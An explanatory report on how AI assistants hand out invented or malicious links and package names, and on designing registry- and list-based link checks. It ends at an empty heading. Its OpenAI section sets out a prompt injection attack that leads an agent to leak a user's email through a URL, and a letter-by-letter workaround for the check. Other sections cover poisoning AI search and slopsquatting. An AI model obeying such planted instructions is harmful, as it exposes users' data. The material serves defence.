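# Checking AI Assistants' Links Against Registries: Who Vouches, Who Governs and What Goes Wrong

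## How assistants come up with links, and how often the links are wrong

An AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent that answers questions in ordinary language and can give its user web addresses or open them for the user. People now ask assistants questions they used to type into a search engine, such as where to log in to a bank, which shop sells a certain brand or where to download a program. The Slovak security company ESET puts OpenAI's ChatGPT at 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

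Some of the web addresses that AI assistants give are wrong. They may lead nowhere, to an unrelated business, or to a phishing page, which is a copy of a real login page that criminals built to collect passwords. One remedy is to check every address against a trusted list before the user sees it. People have tried several versions of this approach on the web since the 1990s, and each time they have had to decide who may add names to the list and what to do when the people who run it make mistakes.

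### Names and their holders

A domain name is the readable name of a place on the internet, such as example.com. The part that someone had to register, here example.com, is called the registrable domain. Its holder controls everything in front of it and can add labels there without asking anyone, as in login.example.com. The full string is called a hostname. A criminal who holds a domain can therefore put a bank's name in front of it.

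The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. To open example.com, a browser first sends the name to a DNS server and gets back the numerical address of the machine to contact. The directory covers every name that anyone has registered and set up, whether or not the owner is honest.

A registry is a record of names and who holds them. For example, one organization keeps the registry of all domain names ending in .com, and others keep registries of companies or software packages. A registrar is a business that sells domain names and enters the buyer in the registry. For most endings, the first customer to pay gets the name, and the registrar does not ask whether that customer is connected to the company the name suggests.

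A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain name. Organizations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers check one at every secure connection. A fake shop can get an ordinary certificate for its own domain as easily as a real shop can, so a certificate shows little more than which domain the browser has reached.

An allowlist is a list of approved addresses, and software that uses one blocks or flags everything else. A blocklist is a list of known bad addresses, and software that uses one lets everything else through.

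A trust anchor is a party or key that a system accepts without further proof and that its other checks depend on. When a clerk accepts a passport as proof of identity without investigating the passport office, the office is the trust anchor. If the office issues passports carelessly, the clerk may accept a false identity no matter how carefully they check the passport.

### Recall and retrieval

An assistant can produce an address in two ways. The first is recall. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next, and the model writes an address as it writes anything else, by adding one likely piece after another. The address of a famous bank appears many thousands of times in the training text, so the likely pieces usually form the correct address. A small credit union's address may appear a handful of times or never. The model still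 produces something that looks right, perhaps the credit union's name followed by "online" and ".com", because recall involves no lookup that could fail to find the address.

Assistants also don't always recall the same address when asked the same question. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs*, says developers deliberately build some variability into answers to keep them from becoming repetitive.

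The second way is retrieval, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The assistant's software turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches matching pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages and links to some of the pages. These addresses nearly always exist, since the search had to find a page there, but the assistant may still link to the wrong page, including one made by a criminal. Many assistants use both methods, searching only for some questions, and often don't make clear which method produced a given link.

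### Invented addresses

The best-known figure on this subject, that AI models get a third of login addresses wrong, loosely describes a result from Netcraft's 2025 test, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Netcraft is a security company that sells the detection and removal of fraudulent sites.

Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models, which answered without browsing the web, where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. The prompts were plainly worded. In one, the user had lost a bookmark; in another, the user wanted the official site to be sure of landing in the right place. Over several rounds the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked (registered but without substantial content) or otherwise inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated,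 legitimate businesses.

The 34% is a share of distinct domains. Netcraft wrote that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand does not own, and Infosecurity Magazine reported wrong answers more than a third of the time, but the count doesn't support either claim. If a model gets the same question a hundred times, it might give the bank's true domain in 95 answers and make up a different false one in each of the other five. A count of distinct domains would then show one right and five wrong, an error rate of 83%, even though 95% of the answers were correct. If the model instead repeated the same false domain many times, the count could understate the error rate. The test is good evidence that models readily invent addresses, but it doesn't reliably show how often users encounter them.

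None of the 33 wrong domains was a phishing site when Netcraft checked. But an attacker could buy an inactive domain that an assistant gives to many people, and would need no emails or advertisements to bring in victims. J Stephen Kowski of the security company SlashNext compared the result to "a roadmap of where confused users will end up". Attackers can exploit software package names that assistants make up in the same way.

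Netcraft reports that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies, and attributes this to their thinner presence in training data. It gives no separate rates, but the explanation fits how models recall information. The 50 brands accounted for 64 correct domains, so at least some companies log customers in at more than one, which matters to anyone who plans to keep a list of correct domains.

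### Live criminal sites

Netcraft had already found a worse case in 2025, outside its test. Someone asked Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, for the Wells Fargo login address because a bookmark had stopped working. The top link led to a fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites, a free hosting service, and the real site appeared further down.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports on tests run in June 2026. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, typically how to access an account online. The 2,905 responses contained 20,706 links, of which 0.28% (roughly 58) were malicious. About 49 responses, or 1.7%, contained at least one malicious link.

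The second percentage is more useful to a user, who reads an answer as a whole. A bad link in seventh place does less harm than one at the top, but Netcraft published no breakdown by position. In one of its examples, the first link in a Copilot answer was a phishing page on a domain that misspelled Wells Fargo's name. In another, a question about the official site of Kohl's, an American department store, brought up a fake shop. Perplexity returned the most malicious results of the four.

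The two Netcraft studies measured different things, so their figures of 34% in 2025 and 1.7% or 0.28% in 2026 don't show that the error rate fell. The 2025 study tested models that answered from recall, while the 2026 study tested products that search the live web. In 2025 a domain counted as an error if the brand did not control it, even if it was empty. In 2026 a link counted only if it led to working criminal infrastructure, which excluded the dead links and harmless strangers' sites that made up the entire 34% in the earlier study. The 2025 rate was also a share of distinct domains, while the 2026 rates were shares of all links and all responses, and the 2026 brands leaned towards very large companies, which assistants handle best. The studies do support the narrower conclusion that assistants with search switched on invent fewer dead addresses but sometimes link to working malicious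 sites, which can steal a password the same day.

### Shops

Wrong links are far more common in answers to shopping questions. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity identical questions about 151 brands. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the test ran in two rounds and produced 6,795 answers, and that the brands included Lululemon, Birkenstock, Stüssy and Le Creuset. The questions covered the best sites to buy a brand, alternative sellers, and the company's regional sites and international shipping.

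Risky sites turned up in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, about 9% overall. Netcraft and Podqi both found Perplexity the worst despite using different questions and definitions, which makes that finding more believable than either test alone would.

The sites Podqi's researchers classed as risky included shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains that a fraudster could pick up later. The researchers counted every mention of such a site, even where the answer told the shopper to stay away. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the risky answers recommended the site as a place to buy, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned against it. Combined with the overall rate, this means that about one answer in twenty recommended buying from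 a risky site.

ChatGPT warned in 24% of its risky answers, the highest rate of the three assistants. If each assistant supplied about a third of the answers, ChatGPT's warnings account for most of the 9%, and the other two warned in only about 3% of their risky answers. Gemini was good at leaving out bad shops, but it seems to have hardly ever flagged the ones it included.

Risky addresses were especially common in answers to questions about regional sites and shipping abroad, appearing in 16% of them. Some of the regional shops in the answers had never existed, and one Perplexity answer described an unaffiliated site as the official Stüssy store and its goods as authentic. Risky links also appeared about twice as often for small brands as for well-known ones. Netcraft had found the same pattern among banks.

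The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two September rounds. With thousands of answers, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The mix of questions may have changed, or the assistants, the search results they draw on, or the scam sites, which come and go quickly. Antipov gives no cause. Google and OpenAI said that they keep improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests but conceded that no system is perfectly accurate. Podqi used its own prompts, and the study did not measure how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money.

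### Pages written for the machine

Criminals have used search engine optimization, the practice of making pages rank high in search results, for as long as search engines have mattered. Criminals and ordinary marketers now also use generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing pages so that AI search finds and repeats them. A page has to succeed at each step of retrieval: it has to come up for the queries that the assistant's software sends out, it has to contain a passage that answers the question directly, and the model has to treat that passage as reliable. The last condition is easy to meet, because the model has very little information for judging an unfamiliar page.

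In early 2026 a BBC journalist wrote one blog post declaring himself a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, and ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users, according to Futurism. Netcraft reports that the post fooled several major search products. In a similar test by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a company Fractl had made up in as many as 100% of test runs (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

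A planted page can mislead an assistant more easily about an invented subject, where no other page contradicts it, than about a big bank's login page, where thousands of pages point to the right place. The regional Stüssy shop is closer to the hot dog example, because if a brand has no shop in a given country, there is no true page to compete with whatever a scammer has written. That may be why assistants did so badly on regional questions in Podqi's test.

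Netcraft cites a study from Fudan University in Shanghai in which AI search products stopped 99.78% of traditional manipulation attempts. But techniques that the researchers aimed at AI retrieval, such as stuffing a page with reworded versions of the likely query or breaking its text into segments, doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. Netcraft doesn't give the original rate, so the size of the problem is unclear. It expects attackers to move towards generative engine optimisation (GEO) and away from buying domains that models are likely to invent. That would make sense for attackers, because a planted page works on current search results, while an invented domain is useful only if the model happens to repeat it.

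In 2025 Netcraft reported that attackers had published more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a service for hosting documentation. The pages targeted cryptocurrency users, and many imitated product documentation or support sites. In another campaign, an attacker targeted programmers with a false interface to the Solana blockchain that sent payments to the attacker's own wallet. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, using fake accounts with credible histories. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. It believes the attacker also designed the accounts to end up in training data, which would lead assistants to give the false address from memory. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT's shopping results included clones of two British retailers'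 sites.

### Who did the counting

The companies that measured how often assistants give out bad links all have a commercial interest in the results. Netcraft sells takedowns, and its 2025 article ends with a pitch for them. Podqi sells brand protection, and its definition of risk includes abandoned domains and sites the assistant warned against, which raises its rate. The figures are still usable because both companies described their questions and counting well enough for a reader to see where the numbers are generous. But the commercial interest is a reason to prefer the narrow figures, such as the share of answers that recommended a risky shop, to the broad ones.

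ESET has the same interest and discloses less. In April 2026, it previewed a product that scans the links in chatbot answers. In September, ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) reported that ChatGPT results were "routinely" leading people to unsafe sites. ESET's researchers had examined 30 days of ChatGPT output worldwide and found fake shops, cryptocurrency scams, imitation login pages and malicious scripts. Unlike the other studies, this one monitored output instead of using prepared prompts. But the release gives neither the number of bad links nor the number of answers, so "routinely" could mean one answer in fifty or one in fifty thousand. Some of the links were already on ESET's blocklist, and it is unclear how many newer scams its systems missed.

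ESET is calmer in its own consumer advice, where it calls the mainstream chatbots safe for everyday tasks and says the larger risk is skills, the add-ons that let an agent run code, download files or connect to outside services. From March 2026 it scanned about 800,000 skills and classed more than 25,000 (around 3%) as suspicious and more than 2,500 (around 0.3%) as malicious. A chatbot's user can read an address before clicking, whereas an agent with a bad skill may connect to one in the background.

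Columbia Journalism Review, which has no security product to sell, compared how eight AI search tools cite news articles and judged all of them bad at it. The testers were as worried by the tools' tone as by their mistakes, because the tools sounded equally authoritative when right and when wrong. None of this settles whether assistants are worse than ordinary search. Netcraft says they are more dangerous, but it doesn't report putting the same questions to a conventional search engine, and conventional results also include scams.

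### Checking the address first

Companies can register likely false domains before criminals do, but Netcraft calls this impractical because the variations are endless and models will keep producing new ones. They can tell customers to bookmark the real login page, but the people in Netcraft's test prompts were asking because they had lost their bookmark. They can also pay for takedowns, which begin only after a scam site is online.

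The security experts in Infosecurity Magazine's report mostly favoured checking links as the assistant answers. Gal Moyal of Noma Security argued that an assistant without guardrails on addresses can mislead its users, and that software can use common practices to vet any response containing a link. The simplest version of this software extracts each address from the draft answer, looks it up, and then shows, flags or drops it.

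How well such a check works depends on the list. A blocklist, which security companies already have, would have done little about the 28 inactive domains in Netcraft's first test, because a site that does not exist yet has given no reason to be blocked. An allowlist of the 64 correct domains would have stopped all 33 wrong ones, but it would have had to include companies' second and third domains and those of little-known local credit unions, where assistants fail most. Checking only the registrable domain would also have let through the fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites, because that domain belongs to Google.

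Someone has to compile such a list, decide who gets on it and take responsibility for its errors. The candidates include the assistants' makers, browser companies, the registries that already record who holds each domain name, public regulators, and firms like Netcraft and Podqi, whose paying customers are the brands that would want to be listed. Everyone who follows an assistant's links would be relying on whoever keeps the list, who could make a legitimate shop disappear from the answers by leaving it out.

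## Deciding what a check must prove

Whoever compiles a list of trusted addresses must first decide what an entry means. The word "verified" beside a link could mean that the address exists, that it was public before the user's conversation began, that its domain belongs to the organization the user named, that the organization is genuine or licensed, or that the page is safe to open now. Each claim must be checked against a different record, and a criminal's page can pass all but one of these checks.

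### One bank, three links

Suppose a user asks where to log in to Marlow Quay Bank, an imaginary bank, and the assistant has three candidate links. (Internet standards reserve the ending .example for illustrations. Here it stands in for endings such as .com.)

- login.marlowquay.example is the bank's real login page.
- marlowquay-login.example is a copy of that page, on a domain that a criminal bought yesterday.
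- marlowquay.freepages.example is another copy, on a free hosting service where anyone can open a site.

On the day the copies go online, the five checks come out like this:

| What "verified" could mean | Record behind it | Real page | Lookalike domain | Page on the free host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The address exists | DNS and registration data | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| It was public before the conversation | A web index | Passes | Fails until a crawler finds it | Fails until a crawler finds it |
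| The domain belongs to the bank | The bank's declared domains | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The bank is genuine | A regulator's register or a restricted ending | Passes | Passes if the software looks up only the bank's name | Passes if the software looks up only the bank's name |
| The page is safe now | A blocklist | Passes | Passes until someone reports it | Passes until someone reports it |

A DNS lookup shows that somebody has set up the name, but not who. The registry's registration data shows when somebody registered the domain and through which registrar. The date is a useful hint, because a bank's login page is rarely on a domain that is one day old. The record may also name the holder, but many holders use a privacy service to keep their names out of it.

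Search engines explore the web with software called a crawler, which records the pages it finds in a web index. The two copies are missing from the index on their first day. But criminals who plant pages for AI search want crawlers to find those pages, so a fake page that an assistant found by searching is probably already in an index.

The bank's own list of domains is the only record in the table that distinguishes the real page from both copies. But the checking software has to get that list from the bank, and the criminal can publish a list on marlowquay-login.example too, with that domain at the top. The software therefore needs some other route to the real list, and whoever supplies that route becomes its trust anchor.

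When a company hasn't declared which domains it owns, software can guess from registration data. *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared each domain's registrar, registration date, listed holder, name servers and privacy settings with the brand's usual pattern. If Marlow Quay has bought every domain from the same corporate registrar for fifteen years, a domain bought yesterday from a discount registrar probably isn't the bank's. The method would also flag a legitimate site that the bank's advertising agency had set up in a hurry.

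A regulator's register lists organizations. If the software looks up "Marlow Quay Bank", finds a valid license and marks a criminal's link as verified, it has treated the real bank's license as evidence that the criminal's page is genuine. The license helps only if something connects it to the link's domain. Some registers make that connection by recording each firm's web address. Restricted endings make it in the address itself, since only US government bodies can hold names ending in .gov and only vetted banks and related organizations can hold names ending in .bank. But many genuine banks use .com, so the lack of a restricted ending doesn't show that a site is fake.

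The license matters most when the user has never heard of the organization. A fraudster can set up a company called "Marlow Quay Investments", buy a domain for it and pass any ownership check, because the company does own the domain. Ordinary shops usually have no license to look up. A company register shows that someone filed the paperwork, which gives a shopper little assurance.

Blocklists lag behind new sites, and in Unit 42's cases malicious content went up within hours of registration. Some attackers delay the listing further by showing harmless content to crawlers and the fake page only to people. But because a blocklist records current danger, it could reveal that someone has hacked the bank's real site. The ownership record could not, since the domain would still belong to the bank.

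A user who wants to log in only needs the check to prove who owns the linked site, but someone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar lender is genuine also needs it to prove that the lender is licensed.

### Comparing an address with a list

Even an ownership check can fail if the software compares the wrong part of the address. Requiring the full address to match exactly is impractical because a bank's site has thousands of pages, and many addresses contain codes that change with every visit, so the bank could never declare them all. Comparing registrable domains is more practical, since the single entry marlowquay.example covers whatever the bank adds before or after it. Filters in use often combine the two methods. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that the AI model Claude uses to open web pages, a developer who lists example.com also admits docs.example.com,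 and can list a single section such as example.com/blog.

Software can't work out the registrable domain from the address alone, because registries set their own rules about where customers' names begin and no formula covers them all. Taking the last two labels works for login.example.com, but for shop.example.co.uk it gives co.uk, under which many unrelated British businesses hold names.

Software uses the Public Suffix List instead. Volunteers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, maintain it with submissions from registries. The list records the endings, such as co.uk, under which separate parties hold names. A registrable domain is a listed ending plus one more label. Browser makers needed the list for cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Without it, one site under co.uk could have set a cookie that the browser then sent to every other site under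 co.uk.

Shared hosts raise the same problem one level down. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, controls everything under github.com but lets its users open websites at addresses like alice.github.io. The list's maintainers describe firewalls that use it to reject the allowlist entry *.github.io, which would let in every GitHub user's site, but accept *.github.com.

If freepages.example is on the list, software treats marlowquay.freepages.example as a separate site that doesn't inherit the host's reputation. If it isn't, software treats every page on the host as part of one site. Adding a small charity on that host to an allowlist by its registrable domain would then let the fake bank pass too. Hosting services join the list only if they ask to, so a checker can't assume that an unlisted host has a single owner.

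The list puts hosting services in a "private" section, separate from the endings run by official registries. According to jefftk's *History of the Public Suffix List*, the split followed a 2011 discussion about whether the two were different kinds of thing. Nobody should be able to get a certificate covering all of co.uk, but one covering all of github.io makes sense, since one company runs those servers. A link check needs the private section because it matters who wrote the page. *The Public Suffix List* (2020), a guide from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, notes that some software uses only the official section. Such software would treat every site on github.io as the same site. Old copies of the list also cause trouble, and its maintainers warn developers not to build a fixed copy into their programs without a way to update it.

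The list doesn't help when a host separates its users only by path. Google Sites puts its customers' pages under one hostname, so the fake Wells Fargo page that Perplexity linked to shared its hostname with many harmless ones. A checker has to either match the path as well or not treat the hostname as evidence about any page there.

Letters from different alphabets can look identical, so even a careful comparison can fail. Anthropic's example is an address that appears to read amazon.com but begins with a Cyrillic letter. Software that compares characters exactly will treat this and the real address as different, but a blocklist entry for one won't cover the other, and a person who copies the wrong one into an allowlist approves the wrong site. Anthropic therefore advises developers to use plain Latin characters where they can.

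The other is the redirect, an instruction that sends a browser from one address to another. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to whatever address is written into the link. An attacker can write a link that begins on the bank's real domain and ends on the fake page, so the software has to check every address along the way.

### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a link check for ChatGPT that guards against a different danger from the fake bank. OpenAI decided against using a list of trusted sites for the check, partly because of redirects.

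Opening a URL sends it to the site's owner. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page that can make the model open a URL such as attacker.example/collect?data= with the user's email address added to the end. The attacker then reads the email address in the site's logs. The user may see nothing, because the assistant can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

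OpenAI identifies two problems with letting the agent open only well-known sites. An attacker can use a redirect on a trusted site to reach an untrusted one. People also visit far more sites than any such list would hold, so a strict list would trigger constant warnings and users would learn to click through them.

Its solution is to check that an address was public before the conversation. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. When the agent is about to open an address by itself, the software looks for that exact address in the record. If it is there, the agent opens it. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

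The check has to match the full URL exactly. An attacker's home page might well be in the index, so matching only the registrable domain would let the leak through. But a URL that ends in this user's email address is very unlikely to have appeared on the public web before the user typed that address.

The argument is about likelihood, so a patient attacker could look for gaps. In principle, someone could publish 26 pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to record them all, and then get an agent to open them in the order that spells out a secret. Each address would be public and harmless by itself.

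OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself while fetching something. It says explicitly that the check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that the site won't try to trick the visitor, or that browsing is safe in general.

At Marlow Quay, the lookalike login page passes the check once the crawler has found it, because its address is public and contains nothing about the user. A genuine password-reset link from the bank fails, because it contains a one-time code that no crawler has seen. These results are right for a check against data leaks but would be wrong as advice on where to log in.

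By March 2026 OpenAI had named the mechanism Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that it also covers page visits and bookmarks in the company's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. When the software detects that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. For people who want more protection, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that restricts live browsing, among other things. OpenAI warns that harmful instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page.

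Anthropic has a different rule for its web fetch tool, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes on his blog. Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, results from the developer's tools or earlier searches. This prevents it from opening addresses it made up. Willison objects that many applications paste untrusted text, such as an incoming email, into what the tool counts as the user's message, so Claude can then open an attacker's address in that text.

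Neither company's rule establishes who owns a domain. If a web search turns up the lookalike bank, its address has appeared in the conversation, so Claude may open it.

### Names that models invent and attackers register

Confirming that an address exists is the easiest check, but it doesn't show that the address is safe. The best evidence for this comes from software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install with a one-line command. Most come from two registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it. Programmers call this slopsquatting.

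*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is the best-known measurement of how often models invent package names. The team gave coding questions to 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 and collected 576,000 code samples. The samples and follow-up questions yielded 2.23 million package names, which the team compared with complete lists from PyPI and npm. Of those names, 440,445 (19.7%) were on neither list, including 205,474 different invented names. The share of invented names averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run.

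Many of the invented names were also predictable. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore run a few prompts, note which names keep coming back and register those.

These figures describe models that are several generations old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November he checked the names against the live registries. The models had invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The best commercial model of 2024 invented 3.59%, so the lowest rate had hardly improved. DeepSeek, the open model, did about as well as the others, whereas open models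 in 2024 did much worse than commercial ones.

Churilov's figures come from models that answered without looking anything up, and their makers have since released newer ones. The prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have entered the models' training data, which would make the rates look better than they are. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieval lowered the share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, including small open ones.

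All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these differed from a real package's name by one character. Someone who registered one of these names could catch users of several companies' assistants.

An existence check catches an invented package name only until someone registers it. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives a harmless example. A model asked for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files may suggest installing "tabula" when the user needs "tabula-py". PyPI does have a package called tabula, but it formats text tables, has nothing to do with PDFs and was last released in 2012. In September 2026, Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four existed.

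Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to estimate how much an existence check would catch. Their program checks whether each suggested package name exists on PyPI, then scores the existing ones for suspicious signs, chiefly how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a code repository. Running mainly a small open model, they got 179 warnings. About half were for packages that existed, so they conclude that an existence check alone would catch only the other half.

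That proportion is uncertain. More than a third of their 300 prompts were adversarial, many of them worded to make the model invent something, and a scoring program, not a person, determined which existing packages were wrong. One name, "pil", accounts for 36 of the 90 warnings about existing packages. Python programmers install the image library as "Pillow" but write "import PIL" in their code, so some of those warnings probably concern correct code. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier version of his shared list for the same reason. Schipper's example shows, without any scoring, that a name can exist and still be the wrong package.

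Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, roughly 1%, had become real packages within about six months. At least one carried malware. He didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some to reserve the names. His list of shared names had gone public by accident in April, which let him test whether publicity attracts attackers. He found no sign that it does, since one of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The test could have detected only a large effect, though. Older registrations worry him too, because at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

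Attackers can move much faster than one percent in six months. Loupia (August 2026) reported in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that someone had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. The packages infected Windows, macOS and Linux machines as soon as a project loaded them, and installed a remote-control program and a data stealer. Their names were plausible, like those that models invent, but this doesn't show that a model had ever suggested them.

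Web domains follow the same pattern. Unit 42's researchers ran 685,339 prompts about 913 brands through two small, cheap models and collected 2.1 million addresses. About 37% were dead and 0.61% were malicious. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke invented addresses, so ordinary users wouldn't see these rates. Their headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains is also hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which only about 87,600 of the dead addresses had an unregistered registrable domain. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such addresses.

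The individual cases are better evidence. Unit 42's models produced a false address for a bank in the United Arab Emirates. A criminal had registered that address 11 months earlier to steal the logins of companies' database administrators. The criminal can't have got the idea from Unit 42's test and may never have asked a model, since the bank's name followed by "business" is an obvious choice for a person or a machine. How the criminal chose the address hardly matters for a link check, because either way the model supplies an address that a criminal holds.

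In another case, the models invented a domain before anyone had registered it. On March 8, 2026, they made up an address for a national postal service's online marketplace, and they kept producing it even on settings that make their answers most predictable. On March 31 someone registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace. An existence check would have blocked the address on March 30, but by April 1 it would have let users through to a page that collected their card details and identity documents.

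## Choosing a list and counting its false alarms

An allowlist of the postal service's own domains would have stopped the fake marketplace on April 1. It would also have stopped any new site the postal service had launched but not yet declared. A blocklist seldom stops a genuine site but misses new fakes, and a web index like OpenAI's both stops genuine sites and misses fakes.

An allowlist's coverage is the share of legitimate links that are on it. If coverage is 95%, the software wrongly flags the other 5% of good links. Whether that is tolerable depends on the share of flagged links that are bad. Even a list with high coverage can produce mostly false warnings, because good links vastly outnumber bad ones.

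### Working through 20,706 links

Netcraft's June 2026 test of four assistants gives realistic proportions. About 58 of its 20,706 links (0.28%) were malicious, leaving 20,648 that were not.

An allowlist that covers 95% of the good links would flag the other 5%, about 1,032, along with the 58 bad ones. Only 58 of the 1,090 warnings, about 5%, would be correct. Netcraft collected 2,905 answers, so users would see more than one warning for every three answers. People who keep seeing false warnings learn to ignore them.

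If the list covers 99.9% of good links, the software flags about 21 good links along with the 58 bad ones, so about 74% of warnings are true. Users would see about one warning per 37 answers. As a rule of thumb, half the warnings are true when the share of good links missing from the list equals the share of all links that are bad. Here, that happens at about 99.7% coverage.

A blocklist containing 60% of the bad sites flags about 35 of the 58 bad links and misses about 23. If it lists no genuine sites, all its warnings are correct.

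| List | Bad links let through | Good links flagged | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist, 95% coverage | 0 | 1,032 | 5% |
| Allowlist, 99.9% coverage | 0 | 21 | 74% |
| Blocklist with 60% of bad sites | 23 | 0 | 100% |
| Web index | Probably most of the 58 | Links with one-time codes, very new pages | Unknown |

The web index does badly here because a crawler had probably found most of the malicious pages already.

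Software can also use two lists together. If it drops the 35 links on the blocklist and shows those on the 95% allowlist without comment, 1,055 links remain. Of these, 23 (about 2%) are malicious, too few to justify blocking them all.

The coverage and blocklist percentages are illustrative, and the results rest on several assumptions. The most important is that no bad link is on an approved domain. The fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites would violate that assumption. If half the bad links were on approved domains like google.com, 29 of them would reach users with the list's approval, even at 99.9% coverage.

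The calculation also treats a link as bad only if Netcraft recognized it as malicious. If its researchers missed some scams, a few of the false alarms were correct warnings. The questions concerned some of the world's largest banks and retail brands, where bad links are rare. Podqi's shopping test found risky sites in about 9% of answers, but it counted answers rather than links, so the rate per link is unknown. If 3% of links were bad, the 95% allowlist would flag 621 bad links and 1,004 good ones, and 38% of its warnings would be correct. The same list could therefore be fairly useful for shopping even if it is a nuisance for bank logins.

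### Popularity as a stand-in for trust

Nobody has an allowlist of the whole legitimate web. Security companies and researchers have often used a popularity ranking instead, on the theory that a site with many visitors is unlikely to be a scam.

In *Tranco*, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) found that four such rankings each measured something different. Alexa, an Amazon subsidiary, mainly used page visits by people who had installed its browser extension. Cisco Umbrella counted the internet addresses that looked up each name through its DNS servers. Majestic counted the networks whose sites linked to a domain, and Quantcast estimated visitors in the United States. The four lists together held about 2.82 million sites, but only about 70,000 appeared on all four.

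They also changed quickly. After Alexa began ranking sites on a single day's data in January 2018, about half of its top million changed every day. A small shop on the list on Monday could easily have dropped off by Tuesday, and an assistant using the list would have begun flagging it even though the shop itself hadn't changed.

Attackers could get onto the lists with little effort. One faked page request was enough to enter Alexa's top million, and in trials the researchers reached a rank as high as 28,798. On May 31, 2018, Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome and Firefox, flagged 2,162 domains on Majestic's list as malicious. At the time, Quad9, a DNS service that blocks harmful domains, exempted every domain on that list from blocking.

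Le Pochat and colleagues responded by building Tranco, a ranking that combines several others. It changed by only 0.6% a day, and an attacker needed at least four times the effort to reach the same rank. They designed it to give researchers a stable sample of popular sites, not to vouch for those sites.

Combining sources reduces the effect of manipulation but does not remove it. Tranco takes Cloudflare's public ranking as one of its five sources. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that domains belonging to Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked routers and cameras, had repeatedly topped that ranking, ahead of Google and Apple. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that the ranking simply measures how many requests the company's DNS service receives. Aisuru's operators had switched their machines to that service in early October. Cloudflare hid the domains on its website,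 but one was still first in the downloadable list, the version that software would use.

An assistant is unlikely to send anyone to a botnet's control server, so this case matters mostly as a demonstration. Any rank in the top million would be enough for a shop scammer.

### Missing sites

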